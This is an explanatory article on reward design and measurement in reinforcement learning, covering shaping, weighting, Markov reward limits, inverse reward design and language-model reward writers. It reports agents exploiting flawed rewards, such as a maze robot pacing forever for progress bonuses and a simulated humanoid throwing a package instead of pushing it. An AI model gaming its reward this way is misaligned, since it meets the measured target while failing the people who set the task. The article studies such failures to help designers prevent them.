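# Reward specification in real-world reinforcement learning: designing a reward and measuring the outcome

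## What is a reward, and how does designing one differ from measuring it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numbers called rewards that grade how things are going, and over many attempts shifts towards behaviour that brings more reward. The main attraction of the method is that nobody has to show the agent the right move, whereas in supervised learning people supply a correct answer for each training example. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to build programs that beat the best human players at Go, to control robot arms, to choose which advertisement a website shows, and to train language models that write code.

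Everything such an agent learns depends on its rewards. In chess, the rules determine who has won, so the program that runs the game can compute the reward in a line or two of code. A robot that tidies a kitchen has no such program. People must decide what counts as tidy and build a way to check whether the kitchen is tidy. These are separate tasks that go wrong for different reasons, although researchers often use one name for both.

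### The learning loop

At each time step, the environment is in some state, which is everything about it that affects what can happen next. The agent receives an observation, which may reveal all or only part of the state. For example, a chess program has the full position, while a robot has a camera image and the angles of its own joints. The agent then takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. The agent picks its actions using a rule called a policy, which gives each available action a probability in each situation, and it learns by changing this policy.

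The usual mathematical model of all this is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, and a reward function. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, write the reward function as R(s, a, s′): it takes a state, an action and the state that follows, and gives back one number. One run of the task from start to finish is an episode, and the sum of the rewards along it is the return:

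G = R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + R(s₃, a₃, s₄) + … up to the final state

The policy and the environment both involve chance, so the same policy earns different returns on different runs. The agent tries to maximise the expected return, J. Nobody can observe J directly, but the average return over many episodes is a fair estimate of it. Policy A counts as better than policy B exactly when J is higher for A, so a reward function in effect ranks every possible policy. A perfect learning algorithm will find the policy ranked highest, even if the person who wrote the reward function would not have ranked it first.

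Many versions of the method also discount rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ, a little below 1, for each step of delay. If a maze-running robot gets a reward of 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else, with no discounting, its return is 1 whether it takes ten steps or ten thousand, so finishing sooner doesn't increase its return. With γ = 0.99, the exit reward is worth about 0.90 after a delay of ten steps and about 0.37 after a hundred, so faster routes earn a higher return. A penalty of 1 for every step spent in the maze would also favor faster routes.

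At the end of an episode, the environment has to be reset, meaning returned to a starting state. Software does this with almost no effort, but in a laboratory a person often does it by hand, for example by putting a cup back in its place.

### Where the number comes from

The definition of return assumes that the outcome of an episode can be observed. This is true in a simulator, which stores the true position of every object, so the reward function can read those values directly. A reward computed from the true state of the world, without sensing error, is called a ground-truth reward. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* that access to the true state can make a reward simple to program in simulation. It is much harder in an ordinary room, where the robot must work out both the state and the reward from its own sensor readings.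 If the reward depends on where a cup stands, software first has to find the cup in the image.

Losing the ground-truth reward can slow learning even before anything goes visibly wrong. Zhu and colleagues simulated a three-fingered robotic hand that had to move an object to a target position. With a ground-truth reward, direct access to the state and a reset between attempts, the learning algorithm needed about 200,000 samples to reach the accuracy threshold. When the reward came instead from a model trained on examples of success, it needed about 700,000. The exact ratio is uncertain because this was one simulated task with three random seeds, but the comparison changed only the source of the reward.

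*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) calls the general situation "partially observed goals". Designers of most reinforcement learning systems assume that the agent experiences the reward directly, even when they allow that other things are hidden from it. But real tasks usually consist of bringing the world into some condition, which the agent can confirm only through imperfect perception. In the paper's example, a robot has to clean an office but has only an imperfect view of part of it. The paper adds that even an abstract reward, such as the score in a board game, needs something physical to compute it, such as a sensor or a set of transistors.

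In the textbook picture, the reward arrives from the environment along with the next state, which makes it easy to overlook how the reward is produced. The reward hypothesis, a well-known statement of the field's outlook, holds that goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a received number. In a real system, receiving that number takes a good deal of hardware. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), a mathematical study of when the hypothesis holds, notes that in practice the goal often belongs to a designer while a separate agent does the maximising, and that the designer may observe more than the agent does. For example, a person at the counter can see the puddle behind the glass, which is hidden from the robot's camera in front.

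A small line of research builds this separation into the model. In a monitored Markov decision process, the environment still generates a reward at every step, but the agent receives only what a "monitor" gives it, which is either a number or a blank. The monitor may be a sensor or a human supervisor. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) describes a supervisor who gives rewards and then leaves. The agent sees no more rewards, but its task has not changed, because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) explains that the ordinary model is the special case in which the agent always sees the reward.

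In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), an agent can press a button to turn monitoring on, but doing so incurs a penalty. Its best policy is to walk to the goal without pressing the button, because it earns the reward for reaching the goal whether or not it sees that reward. Unseen rewards are a different problem from sparse rewards, where informative rewards are rare but the agent can always see them.

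Kazemipour and colleagues make a large simplification in these models by assuming that the monitor is truthful, meaning that it either passes on the true reward or hides it. They need some such assumption, because a monitor that could return any number might always return zero and teach the agent nothing. As a result, the models cover missing readings but not wrong ones, such as those from a camera that mistakes a half-full glass for a full one.

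### Goal, guide and yardstick

People also use a reward for more than one purpose. This section uses the example of a robot learning to pour 200 ml of water into a glass. The designer wants a full glass and a dry table, and a reward can express that goal. At the start of training, though, the robot never gets any water into the glass, so no attempt earns a reward and the robot has nothing to learn from. The designer may therefore add a small bonus whenever the spout moves closer to the glass. This bonus is a hint about method, and practitioners call adding such hints reward shaping. After training, someone has to judge the result, perhaps by weighing the glass after each of fifty trial pours and reporting the average. The quantity people use to judge whether the task was done is the success metric, and the agent may never have trained on it.

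Problems arise when a single reward formula both states the goal and gives the agent hints, and nobody keeps track of which terms do which. Knox and colleagues describe the reward that a shaped agent receives as the true reward plus a shaping reward, and they find the two hard to separate in a field like autonomous driving, where no one has written down the true objective. For example, one published driving reward includes a penalty for changing lanes. The penalty is a reasonable hint, since weaving is a nuisance, but it is wrong as a statement of the goal because it discourages the car from moving over to give room to a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

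They advise defining the true reward and the shaping reward separately, reporting both returns, and, where possible, also using the true return as the main measure of performance. Some shaping methods guarantee policy invariance, meaning that the best policies are the same with or without the hints. An ad hoc bonus has no such guarantee, and it can speed up learning while lowering the best result the agent can reach. A rising reward curve in training may then mean that the agent is pouring better, or only that it is holding the spout near the glass.

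Keeping the success metric separate from the reward also has a practical advantage, because the metric can often use better measurements. A researcher can weigh fifty glasses by hand at the end of a project, but weighing fifty thousand during training would be impractical.

### Engineering and instrumentation

Reward engineering, in the narrow sense, is choosing what to reward and writing it down as a rule. For the pouring robot, that means deciding whether a spill matters, how much, and whether 190 ml is nearly as good as 200 ml. The rule is finished when it ranks outcomes as people would. Reward instrumentation is building what is needed to compute the rule's value in the real world: sensors, software that interprets camera images, automatic tests, or people who label outcomes. This work is finished when the number that reaches the agent matches the rule.

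The literature does not keep to this split between designing a reward and measuring it. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) use "reward engineering" to include building perception systems by hand and adding sensors such as thermal cameras, and much of the work they hope to remove is sensing. They explain that programming a reward for a robot that works from images requires both identifying the state of the objects in the scene and formulating a reliable condition for success. Zhu and colleagues use the term in the same way.

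Other writers extend the term "reward engineering" in different ways. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) applies it to a broad set of techniques for designing reward functions, including using other algorithms to design them. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for programming, sorts earlier work by the source of the reward, its granularity and how designers combine several rewards into one. The source of a reward is largely a question of instrumentation. Daniel Dewey and Paul Christiano have used "reward engineering" in arguments about far more general agents. "Reward instrumentation" is rarer, though Kazemipour and colleagues use it in passing for monitoring equipment that may not cover every situation.

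The narrow senses of "designing" and "measuring" are a convention chosen for clarity. They are useful because design problems and measurement problems need different fixes. If the reward rule for a pouring task leaves out spills, the rule has to change, and a better sensor won't help. A blurred image is a measurement problem, which a more careful definition of a good pour won't solve.

In practice, designing a reward and measuring the outcome depend on each other. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, offer a procedure for non-experts. In its first step, the designer lists the objectives of a task and asks why each one matters, until only fundamental objectives remain. "Avoid traffic," for example, matters because it saves time. Fundamental objectives typically can't be measured directly, so the designer then looks for "outcome variables" that can. Time is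 easy to measure as the duration of the trip in seconds. For passenger discomfort, Shi and Knox suggest a satisfaction score, and for avoiding collisions, peak acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).

A car that brakes hard to avoid a child records a high peak deceleration and no collision. A rule that penalised peak deceleration would therefore penalise the car for braking correctly. The flaw is in the rule, but it arose because the designer needed a quantity that an instrument could measure.

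### Two gaps

A little bookkeeping keeps the two kinds of error apart. Let U be the value of an outcome to the people concerned, R the value that the written reward gives it when computed from the true state of the world, and r̂ (read "r-hat") the measured reward, the number the agent actually receives. Then

U − r̂ = (U − R) + (R − r̂)

The two Rs on the right cancel, so the equation is true by arithmetic and adds no information about the world. It only splits the error into two parts. The first bracket is the specification gap, the difference between what people want and what the written reward specifies. The second is the measurement gap, the difference between the written reward and the instrument's reading. When a gap is negative, the written reward or the instrument makes the outcome look better than it is.

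All three quantities have to be on one fixed scale so that they can be subtracted from one another. If U ran from 0 to 1 and R from 0 to 10, the difference between them would be meaningless. Multiplying every reward by ten does not, however, change how an agent ranks behaviours, and Shi and Knox rely on this fact when they fit weights to the parts of a reward.

Suppose the robot pours 180 ml of water into the glass and spills 40 ml on the table. The designer wrote the reward as the fraction of the 200 ml target that ends up in the glass, so R = 180/200 = 0.90. The people in the kitchen also mind the spill. If they would subtract 0.01 for each millilitre spilled, then U = 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. The curve of the glass slightly distorts the camera's measurement, so it reads 190 ml and the robot receives r̂ = 190/200 = 0.95.

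| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gap, U − R | 0.50 − 0.90 | −0.40 |
| Measurement gap, R − r̂ | 0.90 − 0.95 | −0.05 |
| Total, U − r̂ | 0.50 − 0.95 | −0.45 |

The robot receives nearly the full reward for a pour that its owners would call mediocre, and most of the error comes from the rule. A perfect camera would lower the measured reward to 0.90 but would not reduce the larger error from the rule. This kind of omission is common. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes designers who formalise "perform task X" when they should have written something closer to "perform task X" subject to common-sense constraints on everything else.

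So the designer rewrites the rule to subtract 0.01 for each millilitre on the table. Now R equals U, at 0.50, and the specification gap is zero. But the camera still points at the glass, where it reads 190 ml and registers no spill, so r̂ is still 0.95 and the measurement gap has grown to −0.45. The total error is unchanged. It has moved from the specification gap to the measurement gap, and it will stay there until the robot can see the tabletop. With peak acceleration and collisions, the error moved the other way, from a quantity that was hard to measure to a rule that was slightly wrong.

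A small total is weak evidence that either gap is small, because the two can cancel. Suppose, under the first rule, that the camera had misread the glass badly, at 100 ml. The measured reward would be 0.50, exactly what the pour was worth to the people in the kitchen, but only because two errors of 0.40 in opposite directions cancelled. They might not cancel on the next pour.

How the gaps vary between behaviours also matters. We can compare the splashy pour with a slow one that puts 170 ml in the glass and spills nothing, assuming the camera reads the slow one correctly.

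| | U | R | r̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast pour, 40 ml spilled | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Slow pour, nothing spilled | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

People prefer the slow pour by a wide margin, but the robot receives more reward for the fast one, so it will learn to pour fast. If the measured reward had overrated both pours by the same 0.45, the slow pour would have scored higher and the robot would have learned it instead. Errors are harmful when they favour the wrong behaviour, and an agent that searches for high measured reward tends to find the behaviours those errors favour.

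The split in the formula is better suited to locating a fault than to calculating its size, because U is seldom available as a number. If it were, the designer could use it as R. The figure of 0.01 per millilitre is invented, and a household with an old wooden table would set it higher. Knox and colleagues note that what counts as a good drive also depends on whose interests one includes and on where the car is driving.

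The notation in the papers can also be confusing, because r̂ can refer to either a designed reward or a measured one. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), r* is the designer's true preferences and r̂ is the proxy that the agent optimises because those preferences are hard to specify, so the difference between them is a specification gap. In the work on monitored decision processes, r̂ is the reward as it comes through the monitor.

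### Four kinds of task

Depending on the task, the hard part may be designing the reward or measuring the outcome. The table below sorts four tasks by whether success is easy to state and whether it is easy to measure.

| | Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to state** | Chess: the rules define a win, and the program holds the whole board in memory | Grasping: the object should be in the hand and stay there, but the fingers may hide it from the camera |
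| **Hard to state** | Driving style: the car can log speed, braking and distance to other vehicles, but people disagree about the right mix | A patient's long-term wellbeing: people disagree about what it consists of, and much of it happens years later and out of sight |

The placements are matters of degree and depend on the set-up. Chess moves to the right-hand column when a robot plays on a wooden board and has to use a camera to identify where each piece is. Grasping moves to the left if the robot picks objects out of a tray on a scale, because a drop in weight shows that something has left the tray. Driving style is only partly in the left-hand column because it includes passenger comfort, which no instrument in the car measures directly.

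Money and ingenuity can often move a task from the right column to the left. Moving one from the bottom row to the top is a different problem, because no sensor can determine what people want. Shi and Knox assume that every fundamental objective has some set of measurable variables that captures it, and suggest that a designer who cannot find such a set might redefine the objective. That may be sound advice for a car trip, but for the patient it could mean replacing the original goal with lower blood pressure, which a cuff can measure in a minute.

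## Why is a good reward hard to write even when everything can be observed?

If the pouring robot had perfect sensors, it could measure exactly how much water was in the glass and on the table. There would be no measurement gap, and any remaining error would come from the rule its designer wrote. Researchers who work in simulation can already measure almost everything, yet they write bad rewards often enough that several groups have studied how it happens.

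### Choosing the weights

People usually want several things from a task, and a reward has to combine them into one number. The usual method is a weighted sum with one term for each concern. Listing the terms can be easy, but finding weights that produce the intended behaviour is harder. In *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Roy (2024) measured how quickly this difficulty grows.

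Roy's simulated agent had to reach a goal. The designer also wanted it to look at a marker 90% of the time, stay off lava 99% of the time and have energy left 99% of the time. The reward was

R′ = R − w₁ × [not looking] − w₂ × [in lava] − w₃ × [out of energy]

where R pays the agent for approaching and reaching the goal, and each bracket is 1 while the agent is doing the unwanted thing and 0 otherwise. Roy tried seven values for each weight, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained an agent for three million steps on every combination.

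| Requirements | Training runs | Settings that met them and still navigated well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Several |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

Looking at a marker barely interferes with walking, so the agent met that requirement with all seven weights. Avoiding lava interferes with walking a lot. If the penalties are too low, the agent ignores them, and if they are too high, it neglects the goal.

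With seven values per weight, k requirements take 7ᵏ runs, so five would take 16,807. A grid search can miss a good setting that lies between two of the seven values, so the zero in the last row doesn't prove that none exists. Roy acknowledges that expert knowledge or a better search method would help somewhat. But current algorithms aren't guaranteed to find the best policy, so an agent can fail even with a good reward, and the designer can't easily tell whether to change the weights or the algorithm.

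Roy proposes stating the requirements as limits and letting the algorithm find the weights. The agent then maximises

L = J − λ₁(J₁ − d₁) − λ₂(J₂ − d₂) − …

Here J is the expected return on the main reward, J₁ is how often the agent does the first unwanted thing, and d₁ is how often the designer will tolerate it, such as 10% of the time for not looking. The multipliers λ serve as the weights. During training, λ₁ rises while the agent exceeds its limit and falls once the agent is within it. Most people can judge a limit of 10% of the time more easily than a penalty of 0.25. The designer still has to think of every requirement, because a requirement left out gets no multiplier.

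Weights also determine how much risk the agent takes. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, give the example of a car that receives 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. These rewards rank the three outcomes sensibly, but a trip with a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is better than staying parked. If the owners want the car to stay parked unless the chance of a crash is below 1 in 10,000, the penalty has to be about 100,000. However, some learning algorithms clip every reward to a narrow range, and after clipping, the penalty for a crash may be no larger than the reward for a successful trip.

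The discount factor is also a weight, and it is easy to overlook. Driving simulations often advance ten steps per second. At that rate, with γ = 0.99, a reward keeps 10% of its value after about 23 seconds and 1% after about 46, so a crash a minute away has almost no effect on the return. Knox advises leaving discounting out of the definition of any task that ends, even if the learning algorithm discounts internally.

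### Paying for progress

A reward that exactly matches the success metric is often sparse. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, describe the typical case, which gives 1 for success and 0 for everything else. To give the agent more frequent feedback, practitioners add shaping rewards, most often a bonus for progress.

A careless bonus can reward a different task from the one intended. Suppose the maze robot from the previous section starts five steps from the exit, with a reward of 1 at the exit and γ = 0.99. Its designer adds a bonus of 0.1 for every step that brings it closer, but no penalty for steps that take it further away. Walking straight out earns five bonuses and the exit reward, about 1.45 after discounting. Stepping forward and back forever earns a bonus on every second step, about 5.03 in total after discounting, so the best policy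 is to keep pacing and never leave the maze.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known shaping bugs to badly formed bonuses and worked out which form is safe. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states nearer to success. Each step then earns a bonus equal to the change in potential:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

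Over an episode that runs from s₀ to s_T, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the designer sets Φ to zero in every state that ends an episode, the first term on the right disappears. In a task that never ends, it shrinks to nothing as long as γ is below 1 and Φ stays within bounds. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. The expected return of every policy therefore moves by the same amount, and the policy that was best before the bonus is still best.

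In the maze, let Φ be −0.1 times the distance to the exit, so the starting state has a potential of −0.5. Pacing forever and walking straight out now both earn 0.5 in bonuses, but walking out also earns the exit reward, so the robot does better to leave.

It is easy to miss that the potential must be zero at every state where an episode can end, including failures. Suppose an episode can also end with the robot falling down a shaft three steps from the exit. The potential must be zero there too, so the fall brings a bonus of 0.3. Without that bonus, perverse as it looks, the shaping would add a penalty for falling that the designer never chose. If falling is bad, the penalty belongs in the main reward, where people can debate its size.

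Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other change to a reward, apart from multiplying it by a positive number, can make a worse policy look best in some environment. A designer therefore needs to know more about how the environment works to be sure that such a change is safe. Even adding a constant can change which policy is best. A penalty of 1 per step gives the robot a reason to leave the maze, but if someone adds 2 to every reward, each step inside earns 1 and the robot gains by staying. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes every transformation of the reward that leaves a given task's best policies unchanged.

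Safe shaping only gives the agent a head start. Wiewiora proved this in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* for learners that keep a table of Q-values, which are running estimates of the return from taking each action in each state. A learner whose estimates start from the potential makes the same updates as one that receives the bonuses. Safe shaping leaves the best policy unchanged but doesn't guarantee that the agent finds it quickly, so a poor potential can still mislead the agent for a long time. Shaping also preserves any flaws in the original reward.

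### What designers actually write

The safe form of shaping was published in 1999, but Knox and colleagues found little evidence that research on autonomous driving used it. They reviewed 19 publications, including every one they could find from leading robotics and machine learning venues, and examined 10 in detail with eight sanity checks.

One check compares a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a trip in which it never leaves its parking space. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car, so its return ought to be higher. Knox reports that seven of the nine rewards that allowed this comparison gave the crash the higher return. One of them, published by Min and colleagues in 2019, gives up to 1 per step for speed and subtracts 10 for a collision, so ten steps at the top speed of 80 km/h cancel out a crash.

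A reward can pass this check and still be a poor one. Isele and colleagues' 2018 reward for crossing intersections with a blocked view gives 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each step. Without the step cost, a car that crashes once for every ten successful crossings would score the same as one that stands still. The step cost penalises waiting, so the actual break-even crash rate is slightly higher. Knox and colleagues ran this calculation on the published rewards and converted the results into kilometres per collision, which they could compare with the records of human drivers.

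These calculations cover only the reward formulas and don't show that the trained cars crashed. A car that reaches its destination safely still earns more than one that crashes on the way. The wrong ordering causes harm when the car can't complete the trip safely, for instance early in training or on a road it can't handle, which is also when staying parked matters most.

Thirteen of the 19 publications used shaping. Knox looked closely at eight of these and found none that separated the shaping from the true reward or used a recognised safe method. Only two acknowledged the shaping. Nine of the ten papers examined in detail also left out task information that the reviewers had to get from the authors by email.

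Designers usually write these formulas by trial and error, which may explain much of the difficulty. All eight groups who described their process had written a reward, trained an agent, watched what it did, then adjusted the reward and repeated. In a separate survey, 92% of 24 reinforcement learning practitioners had also used trial and error. This method tunes the reward to one learning algorithm with one set of options, and nobody checks whether the resulting reward describes the task.

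Booth and colleagues tested for this kind of overfitting in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, where an agent has to travel between food and water. They first tried many reward functions under different algorithms and settings. In every experiment, the best reward in one setting differed from the best in another. The rankings of the reward functions hardly agreed, with correlations below 0.2, where 1 means the same order.

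They then watched experts design rewards for the same world. According to Knox, 68% of the experts overfitted their rewards. One participant's first reward averaged a score of 138,092 with DDQN, a standard algorithm, but the participant finally chose another that averaged 1,031 with it. When the food was 15 steps from the water, 53% of the experts had written rewards whose best policies did the task badly, so even a perfect learning algorithm would have failed with those rewards.

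Most of the experts, 83%, had ranked the possible situations from best to worst and given each a number to match. One chose 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. This is a reasonable ranking, but an agent maximises the sum over time. Some invented figures show how that can go wrong:

| | Round trip to the food | Same time spent by the water |
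|---|---|---|
| Food 5 steps away | 5 steps content, 3 hungry, 2 both: 5 + 0.9 − 2 = 3.9 | 10 steps hungry: 3.0 |
| Food 15 steps away | 5 steps content, 10 hungry, 15 both: 5 + 3 − 15 = −7 | 30 steps hungry: 9.0 |

The agent eats when the food is close, but when the food is far away it sits by the water and starves. This happens even though every situation still has the reward the designer thought was right for it.

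One toy task doesn't show how often industrial teams, which may have more time and better checks, make such mistakes. Still, the experts made them in a tiny world with complete information and a clear goal. Knox recommends writing rewards whose totals mean something to a person. For example, if the reward is −1 per step until the goal, the return is minus the time taken, and the designer can ask whether time is what people care about.

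### Goals that no Markov reward can express

In the failures so far, people chose a poor reward when a better one existed, but some goals have no correct reward to choose. The standard kind of reward, called a Markov reward, ignores everything that happened before the current step. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel et al., 2021) shows that some simple tasks have no correct reward of this kind.

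For example, a delivery robot goes through two doorways on every round, always in the same order, and keeps to the left or the right at each. Its owners accept either side, as long as the robot uses the same side at both doorways. Let a_L and a_R be the rewards for going left and right at the first doorway, and b_L and b_R the rewards at the second.

- For left-left to beat left-right, a_L + b_L must exceed a_L + b_R, so b_L > b_R.
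- For right-right to beat right-left, a_R + b_R must exceed a_R + b_L, so b_R > b_L.

Both can't be true, so no choice of numbers works. Discounting doesn't help, because it only multiplies the second reward by a positive factor.

If the state records which side the robot chose at the first doorway, the reward at the second can depend on that choice. A designer who notices the problem and controls the state can often add memory this way easily, so this limit seldom matters much in practice.

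Other limits are harder to remove through engineering. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) reviews a proof that a Markov reward can capture a person's preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, and the fifth concerns timing. One of those four, completeness, requires the person to rank any two outcomes or be indifferent between them. Someone who thinks happiness and justice can't be measured on a common scale violates it. Another axiom rules out some cautious goals, such as judging a policy by the average of its worst 5% of outcomes.

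Roy points out that a correct reward can exist without being simple, and that it may be a formula nobody would think to write. For someone building a particular system, this is more useful than the wider dispute about general intelligence and whether every worthwhile goal comes down to reward. The driving rewards were faulty even though a Markov reward could have expressed what their designers wanted. Designers are far more likely to have this problem than to have a goal that violates the axioms.

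### Reading the written reward as evidence

If designers are fallible, an agent might do better to treat the reward they wrote as evidence of what they wanted. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) develops this idea with the example of Alice, an engineer who builds a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She tests it on maps of grass and dirt paths. Later the robot encounters lava, which her reward doesn't cover, and if it follows the reward exactly as written, it drives straight in.

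The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the environments they had in mind. Let w̃ be the weights Alice wrote, w\* the weights that reflect what she wants, and M̃ the environment she designed for. The model is

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × V)

where V is the expected value, judged by w\*, of the behaviour that w̃ produces in M̃. The number β stands for Alice's skill: the larger it is, the more likely she is to have picked weights that work well. Using Bayes' rule, the robot turns the formula round and computes how probable each candidate for w\* is, given what Alice wrote.

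Alice's test maps contained no lava. A heavy penalty for lava and no penalty at all would have produced the same behaviour on them, so her written reward isn't evidence of which she wants. The robot is therefore fairly sure about grass but very unsure about lava. It plans cautiously, choosing routes that do well under many plausible versions of her wishes, so it drives round the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that in simulated maps this approach did substantially better than following the written reward literally. In their harder tests, the robot had no predefined category for lava and had to detect the unfamiliar terrain from raw features.

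The method can make a robot too cautious, because it can't distinguish dangerous lava from a harmless new rubber mat. A robot that avoids everything its designer didn't consider will be safe but often useless. The method also relies on approximations, since an exact answer would require solving a planning problem for every reward that Alice might have written. Finally, it makes the optimistic assumption that Alice's reward works on the task she wrote it for. In the Hungry Thirsty study, many experts wrote rewards that failed on the task in front of them, and a robot that relied on those rewards as evidence would draw the wrong conclusions with some confidence.

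People teaching a robot attend to some aspects of a task and neglect others, so the robot could ask about the neglected ones. For example, someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may keep the cup well away from a laptop but pay little attention to its distance from people. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) presents a method that detects the neglected aspects in the demonstrations, then shows the person two movements that differ in those aspects and asks which is better. In simulation, it beat a standard way of choosing questions by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few. A user study also found improvements. But the robot asks only about features on a list it already has, and in Alice's case lava was missing from the list.

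### Rewards written by language models

Language models encode common knowledge, such as that lava is dangerous, and can write code. Eureka, a 2023 system by Ma and colleagues, uses both abilities to design rewards. According to *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads a task description and writes several reward functions as programs. The system trains an agent on each one in simulation and keeps the best reward function, which the language model then revises using statistics on how each part of the reward behaved. On standard movement and manipulation tasks, the results matched or beat rewards written by experts.

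Eureka automates trial and error, but it still needs a way to decide which trial went best. It relies on numbers such as the success rate, so a person has to write a test for success. A yes-or-no test is usually much easier to write than a full reward, but the search doesn't account for anything the test leaves out. In one task, a simulated humanoid had to walk to a package, stand behind it, keep contact and push it to a target. Eureka's reward led the humanoid to throw the package to the target instead.

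Reward Design Agent, built by Lee and colleagues, adds a model that evaluates videos of the trained agent. The system splits the instruction into subtasks, scores each from 0 to 1, explains what went wrong and rewrites the reward code. In one round, the humanoid was leaning on the package with its torso, so the system changed the code to reward forward motion only while both hands were touching the package.

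Lee and colleagues measured success with each benchmark's own test. To measure what they call alignment, they had another vision-language model, GPT-4.1, rate how closely videos of the behaviour followed the instruction.

| | Alignment | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 12 tabletop tasks: Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 12 tabletop tasks: Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 4 humanoid tasks: Reward Design Agent | 0.70 | 0.42 |
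| 4 humanoid tasks: Eureka | 0.47 | 0.52 |

The benchmarks' hand-written rewards did worse than both systems, with a success rate below 0.10 on the humanoid tasks. On those tasks, watching the behaviour made it match the instruction more closely but somewhat reduced the number of completed tasks. Success and alignment with the instruction can differ widely. On the package task, the humanoid was already succeeding every time early in the search, when its alignment score was only 0.30, and the score later rose to 0.68.

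Reward Design Agent replaces a narrow success test with a model's assessment of a video. OpenAI made both the model that guided the search and the one that graded the results, so the two may make the same mistakes. A person's ratings of the same videos would be a stronger check. The search also takes a lot of compute, because five rounds with four or eight candidates each require 20 or 40 training runs for a single reward, all in a simulator.

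*Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) presents EARS, a method for designing a reward without any training runs, real or simulated. Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, hold a structured conversation to agree on a few measurable features, such as the share of a population in critical condition and the strictness of a lockdown. They then write code to compute each feature. EARS generates pairs of hypothetical outcomes by picking feature values within plausible ranges, asks which outcome in each pair is better, and fits the reward's weights to the answers.

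The researchers tested EARS on pandemic policy, insulin dosing and highway traffic, with two known rewards to recover in each. The score measures how closely the learned reward's ranking of 500 simulated courses of events matches the known reward's, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For an insulin reward that put health risks first, a language model asked to write the reward directly scored 0.27 from a realistic description of the goal. A far more detailed description, drawn from the known reward's code, gave 0.21, a difference well within the error. EARS scored 0.85 when a language model answered its questions using the realistic description. But for a traffic reward that balanced speed against safe distances, EARS scored about zero, while direct prompting scored 0.27.

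EARS needs no success test, but it does need someone to say which outcomes are better. In the experiments, the answers came either from a language model or from the known reward, which a real designer wouldn't have. To get answers about imaginary outcomes, the researchers fitted a stand-in for the known reward on the same 500 courses of events that they later used for scoring, which could make the results that relied on the known reward look better than they should. The researchers also didn't train agents on the finished rewards, and a reward that ranks 500 sampled outcomes well can still give badly wrong scores to the extreme outcomes that an agent would seek out.

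Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave tests with human stakeholders to future work. Some of the imagined outcomes may be physically impossible, and the researchers don't yet know whether people can give sensible answers about those. For example, a health official might be asked to choose between a short, mild lockdown with few critical cases and a long, strict one with many. The first is clearly better, but it may be impossible to achieve.

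## Why can a robot often not tell whether it has succeeded?

Some goals are easy to state and agree on, such as pouring 200 ml of water, opening a door or picking something up. A person can usually see at a glance whether the robot has succeeded, but researchers have often had to add special equipment to determine this from the robot's sensor readings.

### A different instrument for each task

Water is hard to measure because it is transparent, and it doesn't show up on the depth cameras that many robots use to judge distance. Schenck and Fox (2016), in *Visual Closed-Loop Control for Pouring Liquids*, heated the water to about 93°C and filmed it with a thermal camera, so that hot pixels counted as water. To convert pixels to millilitres, they used a 3D model of each container to work out which pixels would look wet at each fill level, then chose the volume that best matched the image.

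They also had to align the thermal camera with the robot's ordinary one, which they did by shining a spotlight on a paper checkerboard. The black and white squares warmed by different amounts, so the pattern appeared in both images. The method overestimated the volume in all three of their containers when they compared its results with a scale, so they fitted a separate correction for each. They thought it unreasonable to expect anyone to repeat that for every cup in a house.

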